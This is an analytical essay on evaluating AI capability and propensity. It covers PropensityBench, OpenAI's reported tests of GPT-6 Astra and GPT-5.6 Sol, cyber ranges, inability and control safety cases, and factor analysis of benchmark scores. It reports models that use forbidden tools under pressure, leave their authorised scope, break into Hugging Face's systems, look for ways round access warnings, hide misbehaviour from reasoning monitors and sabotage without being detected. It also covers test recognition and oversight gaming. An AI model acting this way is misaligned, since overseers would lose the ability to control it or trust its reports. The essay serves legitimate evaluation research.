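Ability and inclination can each distort a test of the other. A model that knows more will make fewer false statements, even if it is no more honest. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to keep ability from distorting their test of propensity by giving models a simulated version of the dangerous ability, so that the models only had to decide whether to use it.

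In each scenario, the model has a job and two tools that can finish it. One is safe, and the other is harmful and forbidden. The instructions say that both achieve the same result, and they warn about the consequences of using the harmful one. The safe tool always returns an error that the model can't fix. The model can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. Over up to 12 more rounds, it receives increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline, lost revenue or its own replacement. The researchers wrote 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and AI systems that copy themselves or seek resources. Pairing each scenario with each of six kinds of pressure produced 5,874 tests.

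A model's score is the percentage of tests in which it used the forbidden tool at least once, averaged over the four areas. In half the comparisons, the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent name but left its function and the warnings unchanged. The table shows six of the 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, innocent tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
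| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same score without pressure, but under pressure one used the forbidden tool in 12.2% of tests and the other in 77.8%. A test without pressure would have missed this difference. Ignorance of the rules can't explain the results, because the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time when the researchers asked whether the forbidden tool was allowed.

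The increase from 18.6% to 46.9% may not come from pressure alone. Without pressure, a model had at most 12 turns in which to use the forbidden tool, while a full test allowed up to 156. A model with a small chance of misusing the tool on each turn would score higher in the longer test even if the pressure messages had no effect. For a few models, however, over 90% of the misuse came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages did have an effect. Repeating the long test with neutral reminders in place of these messages would show how much of the increase is due to pressure.

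The design also doesn't completely remove the effect of ability. The safe tool requires information that the model has to collect with other tools, while the forbidden one needs no input. A model that is bad at collecting information might turn to the forbidden tool because it is easier to use. And since the safe tool never works, the scores measure what models do when the permitted option fails, not how often they break rules in ordinary work.

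Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.10 between these results and a popular measure of general ability, and concluded that the two are largely unrelated. But with 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so the data are compatible with no relationship or with a fairly strong one in either direction.

### When a model recognises a test

Any model might notice that a scenario is artificial. This matters less for measuring ability than for measuring propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it is not being tested. A model that knows it is taking a maths test still has to solve the problems, so its score is good evidence of what it can do unless it deliberately underperforms. When the test is of propensity, recognising it can change the behaviour that the evaluator wants to measure.

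Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and follows the rules in all of them, but breaks the rules in 20% of the tests it mistakes for real work. The evaluator will observe violations in 0.1 × 20% = 2% of cases, while the rate in real work could be ten times as high. Recognition can also make the observed rate too high, because a model that treats a scenario as a game might use a forbidden tool that it would leave alone if the consequences were real.

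METR found that Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI looks for similar behaviour, which it calls metagaming, where a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. If the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the test result, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming. But OpenAI can count only the metagaming that appears in a model's written reasoning. It found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information. Less metagaming in Astra's reasoning would therefore be weak evidence that Astra recognised fewer tests.

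METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. But better training would also reduce visible misbehaviour, so evaluators would need other evidence to tell which explanation was right.

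Tasks that resemble real work can provide such evidence, because a model should find them harder to recognise as tests. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 programming tasks from its own staff. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by examining the models' written reasoning, so some of the improvement could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less of its misbehaviour.

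### What the figures of 48% and 0% describe

When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, it reported that in a new test, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI built the test after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while working on difficult security problems. It chose some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in attacking software, and planted a tempting target outside the assigned one. A well-behaved model should leave the planted target alone even if it can't solve the problem.

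Astra never went after the planted target, and its capability results make it unlikely that this was because it had no need of the target or couldn't reach it. It solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time, so it nearly always had a reason to look elsewhere. It probably also had the skill, since reaching the planted target was about as hard as some of ExploitGym's easier problems and Astra solved 42.4% of ExploitGym as a whole. Sol, which behaved worse in this test, solved 30.3%.

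OpenAI ran both models without production safeguards, so neither percentage describes the product that customers use. The rate also depends on the settings. Sol's is 55.4% in the system card, which used maximum reasoning effort, and 48% on the launch page. The number of runs limits what a zero can show. If Astra had made no attacks in 300 independent runs, for example, its true rate could still be as high as 1%. OpenAI says the result is limited evidence about other tasks, because the test used only two planted services and unusually difficult problems.

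Astra did less well in other tests. When Astra met a barrier during office work, such as an access warning, it looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. In tests of office and browser work, OpenAI also measured how often the models caused unintended harm, such as making an unauthorised purchase or disclosing private data. The rate was 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra. When OpenAI added its standard instructions about asking the user for confirmation, Sol's rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%. A few paragraphs of instructions thus prevented more than half of Sol's failures and narrowed the gap between the models from 15.4 percentage points to 5.0.

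Independent evaluators also saw Astra exceed its limits. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, says the system card describes outside tests in which Astra created fake identities and tried to tamper with software that other programs depend on. These attacks were simulated, and the tests differed from OpenAI's, so they don't contradict OpenAI's 0% result. But they show that it would be wrong to shorten that result to "Astra stays within its authorised scope".

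## When is it enough to test capability alone?

An evaluator can test capability alone if the model is too weak to cause the harm in question, because the model's inclinations and its users' intentions then make no difference. This avoids the need for tests of inclination, which are hard to interpret.

Suppose the harm is a break-in at a power company. For a model to cause it, the model must have the capability (C), the model or a user must be inclined to use it (I), an opportunity such as access to the network must arise (O), and the safeguards must fail (F). The probability of harm is therefore

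P(harm) = P(C) × P(I | C) × P(O | C, I) × P(F | C, I, O),

where the bar means "given". No factor can be greater than 1, so the probability of harm can't exceed P(C). If tests leave only a 2% chance that the model has the capability, the risk is at most 2%, however badly the safeguards work. But if tests show that the model definitely has the capability, P(C) is 1 and the risk could be anything from 0 to 100%.

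This is the inability argument. Developers can present it in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) distinguish inability from two other arguments. A control argument holds that existing safeguards would stop the model from causing the harm, and a trustworthiness argument holds that the model could cause the harm but would reliably behave well. They chose inability for their template because it was the simplest and best understood, and because developers at the time mostly relied on it, whether or not they said so.

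### A template for the inability argument

Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divide it into smaller claims until a test result can support each one. They separate known kinds of attack from new kinds that AI might make possible, and the inability argument covers only the known kinds. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for new kinds their template relies on monitoring after release and a plan to withdraw the model. Withdrawal fails if the developer has published the model for anyone to copy, and even with a closed model the developer has a commercial reason to delay.

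For these, evaluators specify an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the main example, the attacker is a data analyst or engineer without security training who has up to $1,000 and several weeks, and the target is critical infrastructure. The claim is that the model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, someone with one to three years' experience. To test it, evaluators need to know how well people at both levels perform without the model. Suppose analysts working alone solve 10% of a set of security tasks and apprentices solve 40%. If analysts with the model solve 15%, the result supports the claim, and if they solve 45%, the claim is false. The evaluators may also test the model by itself, because an attacker with some technical skill could build it into an agent that achieves more than the attacker could by chatting with the model.

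A low score supports the claim only if the evaluators tried as hard to bring out the model's ability as the attacker would. This is a reasonable standard for the analyst, but a government might train the model further on a private collection of software flaws that no evaluator has. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark low enough to leave a margin for such improvements.

They also list ways the argument could fail, including the temptation for a developer to pick tasks its model does badly. Some claims have no supporting evidence, such as the claim that the evaluators have thought of every reason a model might score below its ability. The template also treats each claim as either true or false. If the argument needs eight independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all eight are true is only 66%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025)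 uses this template to show how confidence in the conclusion could be derived from confidence in the separate claims.

### Choosing a task to stand in for the real one

Evaluators can't test a model on a real power company, so they use proxy tasks instead. The proxy must be no harder than the real activity if they want to rule a capability out, and no easier if they want to establish it. For example, someone who can't steer a car round an empty car park can't drive in city traffic, but someone who can steer round it may still be unable to drive in traffic.

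A proxy can accidentally be too hard. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its short cybersecurity tasks so that it can compare results over several years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what models can do. The limit is sensible for measuring a trend, but failing a task under it would be poor evidence that a model can't do the task, since an attacker can pay for more tokens.

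Biology evaluations often use proxy tasks that are too easy. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 people did practical laboratory work, and models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on how many completed it. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying one out, so the first result doesn't establish that a model helps non-experts do the laboratory work.

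It is also hard to say which of two tasks is harder for a model. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the least demanding dangerous activities first, reasoning that a model that fails these is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests models on cybersecurity, gives reason to doubt this. Irregular sorted 226 challenges on real software and hardware by how hard it expected them to be.

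| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol solved | GPT-6 Astra solved |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra solved more hard challenges than medium ones. An evaluator who tested Sol only on the easy challenges and took its 14% success rate as a ceiling for the rest would have been slightly wrong. The predictions were better at the highest difficulty level, where neither model solved any challenges.

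### What Claude Mythos Preview did in AISI's tests

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports how Anthropic's model performed on two kinds of proxy in April 2026. In the simpler kind, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a deliberately flawed system. No model could complete the expert-level tasks of this kind before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. A later AISI comparison, reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, gave Mythos Preview a success rate of 68.6% on expert tasks, so the exact figure shouldn't carry much weight.

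These tasks test skills separately, while a real attack requires many of them in sequence. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average across all ten, which implies an average of about 18 in the seven failed attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

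AISI supplied some of what a real attacker would need and left out much of what a real attacker would face.

| Condition | In the simulation | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Testers told the model to attack | Whether it would do so unprompted |
| Access | The model started inside the network | Whether it could get in by itself |
| Computation | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | How much better it would do with more |
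| Target | A small network with flaws built in | Whether it could attack a well-maintained one |
| Defence | No active defenders or defensive software | Whether defenders would stop it |
| Alerts | No penalty for setting them off | Whether it could work unnoticed |

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own once given access. The range is about as hard as attacking such systems in reality, so success on it shows that the model has this capability. The range is too easy to represent well-defended systems, and AISI said it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack those. AISI said "at least" because the model was still improving when it reached the token limit. The conclusion doesn't depend on whether the model would ever choose to attack anyone, which AISI didn't test here.

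Ten attempts give only a rough success rate: with 3 successes, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. This interval applies only to repeated attempts on this network under these conditions, and the rate on another network could fall outside it. The interval's width hardly matters for the claim that the model *can* complete the range, since a single genuine success would have been enough to show that.

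Failures are a different matter. If a model fails all ten attempts, the highest success rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, comes from solving

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05,

which gives about 26%. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time. An attacker who could afford 50 independent attempts with it, and whom nobody caught after the early failures, would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who wants to rule out a capability therefore needs many more attempts than someone who wants to establish it.

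### Why the failure on Cooling Tower meant little

Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in April. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the equipment that runs machinery in a plant. The model got stuck in the part of the range that is ordinary office computing, so the failure is little evidence of how it would have done on the industrial part.

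The steps come in a fixed order, and a model that fails one never attempts the next. To measure skill at industrial systems alone, AISI could start the model beyond the office network, just as it started the model inside the company network in both ranges. The failure still matters to anyone whose plant lies behind a similar office network, because an attacker would also have to get through that network.

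In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" between versions could easily be chance, since Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison for small samples, gives p = 0.37. Completing Cooling Tower at all matters more for an inability argument. A developer who had argued in April that Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower would have had to withdraw the argument a month later, although the model's name hadn't changed.

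### Inability has become harder to argue

A safety margin also shrinks as new models appear. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If a dangerous activity takes a human eight times as long as the tasks that the best model completes reliably, the margin would last three doublings, or about 14 months at that rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than this trend, though AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new trend.

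Some arguments presented as inability arguments also depend on safeguards. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's claim that its models were unable to cause severe harm inside Google by scheming, or secretly pursuing their own goals. DeepMind's case assumed that Google was overseeing the models, so the paper describes it as really a control case. For example, a robot maker that builds Google's model into its products can rely on a true inability, but not on oversight that exists only at Google. According to the paper, inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable models.

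Another problem arises when several models work together. *Safety is Non-Compositional*, a 2026 preprint, proves that two agents may each be unable to reach a harmful goal and yet reach it in combination. The proof needs only a goal that requires two capabilities together and two agents that have one each. The mathematics is simple, as the preprint notes, and it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But it means that a developer who sells teams of agents has to test the team as a whole, because separate inability arguments for its members don't establish that the team is unable to reach a harmful goal.

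None of this refutes the template, which Goemans and colleagues called a proof of concept. They thought inability arguments could later become part of a broader safety case that also evaluates alignment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched a similar argument and didn't claim it would be sound even for the next few models. The template is still useful for smaller models and for harms that remain far beyond what any model can do.

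### METR's reason for testing capability first

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it concentrated on what the model could do rather than on its alignment, which is how well a model's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. METR considered capability the more important limit on the risk that current models would cause a catastrophe by escaping human control, but it expected alignment to become increasingly important as capabilities improve.

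The formula at the start of this section shows why. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is capable enough to cause the catastrophe, and that a model that capable would have either a 10% or a 100% chance of causing it, depending on its alignment. The risk is then either 0.1% or 1%, so a test of alignment can reduce it by at most 0.9 percentage points. If the chance that the model is capable enough rises to 90%, the risk is either 9% or 90%, and the same test can reduce it by up to 81 percentage points, 90 times as much.

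METR's reasoning is sound if the model lacks the capability, but its test of Sol was too inconclusive to show that. The reasoning also applies only to the catastrophic harm METR was considering. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face's systems. This was far short of a catastrophe, so it doesn't contradict METR. But the models were already capable of a break-in of that size, so the outcome depended on whether they would stay within their instructions. CSIS notes that a model can be dangerous or misaligned without being both.

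### Is safety a property of the model at all?

In their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that evaluators look for safety in the wrong place because, with a few exceptions, a model's safety depends on where and how people use it. For example, an email that tricks an employee into opening a harmful attachment may itself be an ordinary note about a deadline, and the model that writes it isn't given the attachment. Developers could make the model refuse such requests only by making it refuse to write emails, which would also stop honest marketing. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

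They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming email. They also recommend measuring marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. They make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and they think work on the model itself can still be useful.

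In his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe agrees with much of the essay but objects to ruling out any level in advance. He says some protections work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already granted that it is sometimes worthwhile to train a model to refuse. They still differ over where most of the effort should go.

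The essay makes a good objection to calling a capable model safe based on tests of the model alone. The objection is weaker against the inability argument, because a model that can't help with an attack in any realistic setting is safe in that respect in all of them. But the inability argument covers few harms, because it works only for those that require some unusual skill. In the email example, no developer can claim inability, because any useful language model can write a convincing email.

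Narayanan and Kapoor also think capability tests can be useful even when they don't show that a model is unable to do something. They want testers to find out what attackers will soon be able to do, such as using a model to automate a complex attack from start to finish, so that others can prepare. AISI's ranges provide this kind of warning. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer outsiders to do the testing, because a developer that builds the strongest possible attack with its own model may discover a danger it can't fix.

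Their main argument concerns misuse, where the model lacks the context to recognise a bad purpose. The argument applies less well to a model that acts for itself. The conduct of the models that broke into Hugging Face was part of the problem, because they weren't unknowingly helping a criminal. Either outside defences or better training could have stopped them.

Safety engineers have tried to connect the two levels. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, contrast "upstream" work on the model with "downstream" work on its use, such as assessing whether a self-driving car is safe for the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that developers supply each model with a safety case written for the companies that build on it. The case would list the conditions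 under which its claims hold and what these companies must do to maintain them. It would also give capability results for an exact version and set-up, so that the companies could tell when the results no longer applied.

### What OpenAI had to test once Astra was capable

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could no longer rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level, the higher of the two cybersecurity levels it had been using to assess its models. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

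OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored its work and paused internal uses that didn't meet the new requirements, all without waiting for proof. A capability test was enough for this decision, because wrongly assuming that Astra was harmless could do far more harm than a few weeks of unnecessary precautions.

On 1 September, OpenAI made Astra the first model it had designated Critical. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Irregular also found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in widely used products, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In Irregular's browser test, one of the browser's main protections was off. Both reports can be right, because the targets were different and failing one set of tests doesn't show that Astra lacks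 the ability. But OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and its announcement describes only two, so outsiders can't check that part of the claim.

Once the capability was established, OpenAI had to show in other ways that Astra was safe to release. It said harm could come from a malicious user directing the model or from the model taking unauthorised action by itself.

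To assess the risk from malicious users, OpenAI tested whether Astra would refuse requests written to get around its training. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real users also face filters outside the model and the risk of losing their accounts, and OpenAI chose these requests because they were difficult. To know how much the filters help, evaluators have to test them together with the model, because wording that gets past the model may also get past a filter.

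An honest user may also lose control of the model if someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. In OpenAI's automated tests, these attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time before Astra and 0.21% with it.

OpenAI tested the model's own conduct with the planted targets described earlier, which Astra left alone. In another test, an automatic reviewer had just refused to let Astra take an action during office work, and Astra never tried to get round the refusal. That result applies only to this kind of refusal, because Astra did sometimes look for a way round other barriers in the office-work test described earlier. These tests were necessary even before release, because a model running inside OpenAI can cause harm without a malicious user. According to OpenAI, Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely, and the company encrypted stored copies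 of the model.

OpenAI also relies on monitors that read Astra's reasoning and stop suspicious work, but when testers told Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI hasn't found that Astra does this unprompted, though on 9 September it added to its safety report that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. It released the model because it judged that training, filters and monitoring together reduced the risk enough. Tests of Astra's hacking skill could not have supported that judgement.

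## Does strength in one respect predict strength in others?

GPT-6 Astra's skill at hacking may be evidence about its other skills, even though it couldn't show whether the model would stay within its instructions. If models that are good at one thing are usually good at most things, an evaluator could run a few tests and infer how well a model would do on others.

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, ranked models on about 15 benchmarks and compared each pair of rankings. The median Spearman correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in coding therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

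Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words because both feet and vocabulary grow with age, but shoe size would predict very little among ten-year-olds. Similarly, METR's time-horizon tests cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering only a short period may disagree more. Someone choosing between two models released in the same month should expect a weaker relationship than 0.73.

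### How factor analysis works

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, lay behind all of them. Factor analysis is a way to find out how many hidden abilities are needed to account for a set of correlations. It assumes that

x = Lf + e,

where x is the list of a model's test scores and f its level on a few hidden factors. L contains the loadings, which give the strength of each factor's effect on each test, and e covers whatever is peculiar to one test, including random error.

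With a single factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. If a mathematics test has a loading of 0.9 and a coding test has a loading of 0.8, their scores should correlate at 0.72. The factor explains 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in the mathematics scores and 64% in the coding scores. If some tests correlate more strongly than one factor can explain, the analyst adds another factor.

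Many AI researchers use a simpler method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. If every pair of K tests has the same positive correlation r, this first component explains

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

of the variance. With r at 0.5, that is 60% for five tests but only 51% for 39. Five completely unrelated tests would still give 20%. A higher percentage in one study than in another may therefore mean only that the first used fewer benchmarks.

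### One factor or several?

Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension (33%), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%), with all figures rounded. The factors were only moderately correlated, and training a model to follow instructions seemed to affect them differently. Models trained this way tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50), which here meant predicting the next words of a text.

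This is evidence against a single general ability, but it isn't strong. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90. The study had only slightly more models than tasks, and 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* and reached a different conclusion. According to Ryan Kearns's master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they cut 3,862 language models to 591 by removing near-duplicates. They tried to fit a statistical model with separate abilities taken from human psychology, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but the fit wasn't acceptable. A statistical model with one general factor and a smaller factor for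 reading, writing and specialised knowledge fitted well. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, and Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence.

Zhou and colleagues cited these two studies to show that the number of factors depends on the models included. More recent work has not settled the number either. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variance in a large collection of benchmarks from 2023 onwards. A second component, which is only borderline significant, gives positive weight to tasks in which a model acts on its own, such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weight to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

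The general factor may also have weakened. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component explained 90% of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models, compared with a typical 40–60% in tests of people. When he split the models by release date and used four of the benchmarks, the share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months and 64% after that, when companies began to release reasoning models.

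That decline could mean that models have started to specialise, but the last group contains only four models, and Krakauer says such a small group can't confirm a second factor. The benchmarks had also become too easy. When every model scores near the top of a test, the remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers the correlations even if the models' abilities are as closely related as before. Testing new models on harder benchmarks would be a better way to check for specialisation.

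### Size mistaken for ability

Larger models do better at most things, so a factor that seems to be a general ability might only reflect size. Kearns argues that earlier studies mistook one for the other. Burnell and colleagues, and Ilić and Gignac, used methods designed for people, who have no equivalent of a parameter count, and their equations include no term for size. Without that term, the effect of size would probably appear as a general factor.

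Computer scientists use scaling laws to predict a model's performance from its size or from the computation used in training. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues extended this approach by using principal components of benchmark scores as measures of ability, and using those measures to predict performance on other tasks. But principal component analysis has no term for error. If some models lose marks on one benchmark because of an awkward answer format, the lost marks count as a lack of ability.

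Kearns combined the two approaches. In his model, size affects several abilities, and these abilities affect the scores, with room for error at both steps:

ability = w × log(size) + residual

score = loading × ability + error.

He also replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, because scores can't go above 100% and guessing keeps them above zero. He fitted this model to the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles. The tasks include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them.

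Before fitting it, he checked how much of the agreement between tasks was due to size. The average correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when he subtracted the score that size alone would predict. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but a moderate correlation remains among models of equal size.

A conventional factor analysis of these data produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the explained variance. Kearns's model produced three substantial factors, with 41%, 36% and 14%. His results don't quite support his conclusion that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size. When he used the S-shaped curve but left size out, he got almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor broke up because he changed the curve, not because he added size. Size also explained only about 47% of the variation in the dominant factor.

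Adding size improved the model on measures that reward simplicity but slightly worsened the ordinary measures of fit. Kearns then tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time, fitting the relationship on the weakest 80% of models and predicting the scores of the strongest 20%.

| Method | Average squared error on the strongest models |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.56 |
| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues | 1.47 |
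| Kearns's combined model | 1.16 |

Both methods that use other test scores predicted much better than size alone. The combined model's advantage over principal components wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The combined model predicted better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but a fair coin flipped 19 times would come up heads at least 12 times about 18% of the time. Kearns has a good argument for separating size, ability and error, but he hasn't yet shown that separating them improves predictions.

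### Why do the scores rise together?

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general factor, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Either way, scores on existing benchmarks would rise together.

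Which of the two explanations is right matters to someone who wants to skip a test. If the deep one is right, a good mathematics score is evidence about skills that nobody has tested. If the contingent one is right, the score is evidence only about skills that developers also worked on, and a rare skill with no commercial value might not have improved at all.

Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on programming and other autonomous work, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. A better test would check whether the general factor predicts results on an unusual task that no developer had trained for. Epoch AI points out that this is hard to arrange because outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

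### From many models to one

Even a strong correlation across models leaves much uncertainty about any one of them. Suppose scores in mathematics and coding correlate at 0.73 and both follow a bell curve. A model one standard deviation above average in mathematics should be about 0.73 standard deviations above average in coding, but the 95% range for that prediction runs from about 0.6 standard deviations below average to 2.1 above. Roughly one such model in seven would be worse than average at coding.

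Correlations also don't measure the level of performance. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% in mathematics and 4%, 5% and 6% at operating a computer. The correlation is perfect, yet all three are good at mathematics and very poor at operating a computer. Factor analysis has the same limitation, because it starts from correlations. And if every model scores zero on a task, the scores don't vary, so the task drops out of the analysis. To learn one model's strengths and weaknesses, an evaluator has to test that model on each ability, as Zhou and colleagues did with their demand scales.

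METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used published results from nine benchmarks to compare models' time horizons in different fields. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. The best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, competition mathematics and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, which means operating ordinary software through its windows and buttons. A model with a 90-minute horizon in mathematics would therefore have a horizon of only about one or two minutes in visual computer use.

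The horizons were growing at similar rates, doubling every few months, with computer use about two years behind. At one doubling every four months, a two-year lag is a 64-fold difference. Self-driving improved much more slowly, doubling in about 20 months. METR couldn't calculate a meaningful horizon for video understanding, because questions about long videos were hardly more difficult than questions about short ones.

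The figures are rough. For some benchmarks METR had only an overall percentage, so it had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It was very uncertain about OSWorld, the main test of visual computer use. OSWorld's creators attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests that many models chose the right action but clicked the wrong spot on the screen. Inaccurate clicks wouldn't explain the similar weakness on WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying code instead of looking at an image.

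In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the researchers behind the time-horizon method repeated the comparison and added that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The note includes no method for this estimate, so it is better treated as an illustration than as a result. Newer models have much longer horizons in software work, and the 2025 figures for computer use are probably out of date too. But if two horizons double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

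These gaps are compatible with the high correlations. If a new model is much better than its predecessor at mathematics, it is probably also better at operating a computer. But only a test of computer use can show whether it is good enough to do someone's expense claims.

### Do safer scores just mean stronger models?

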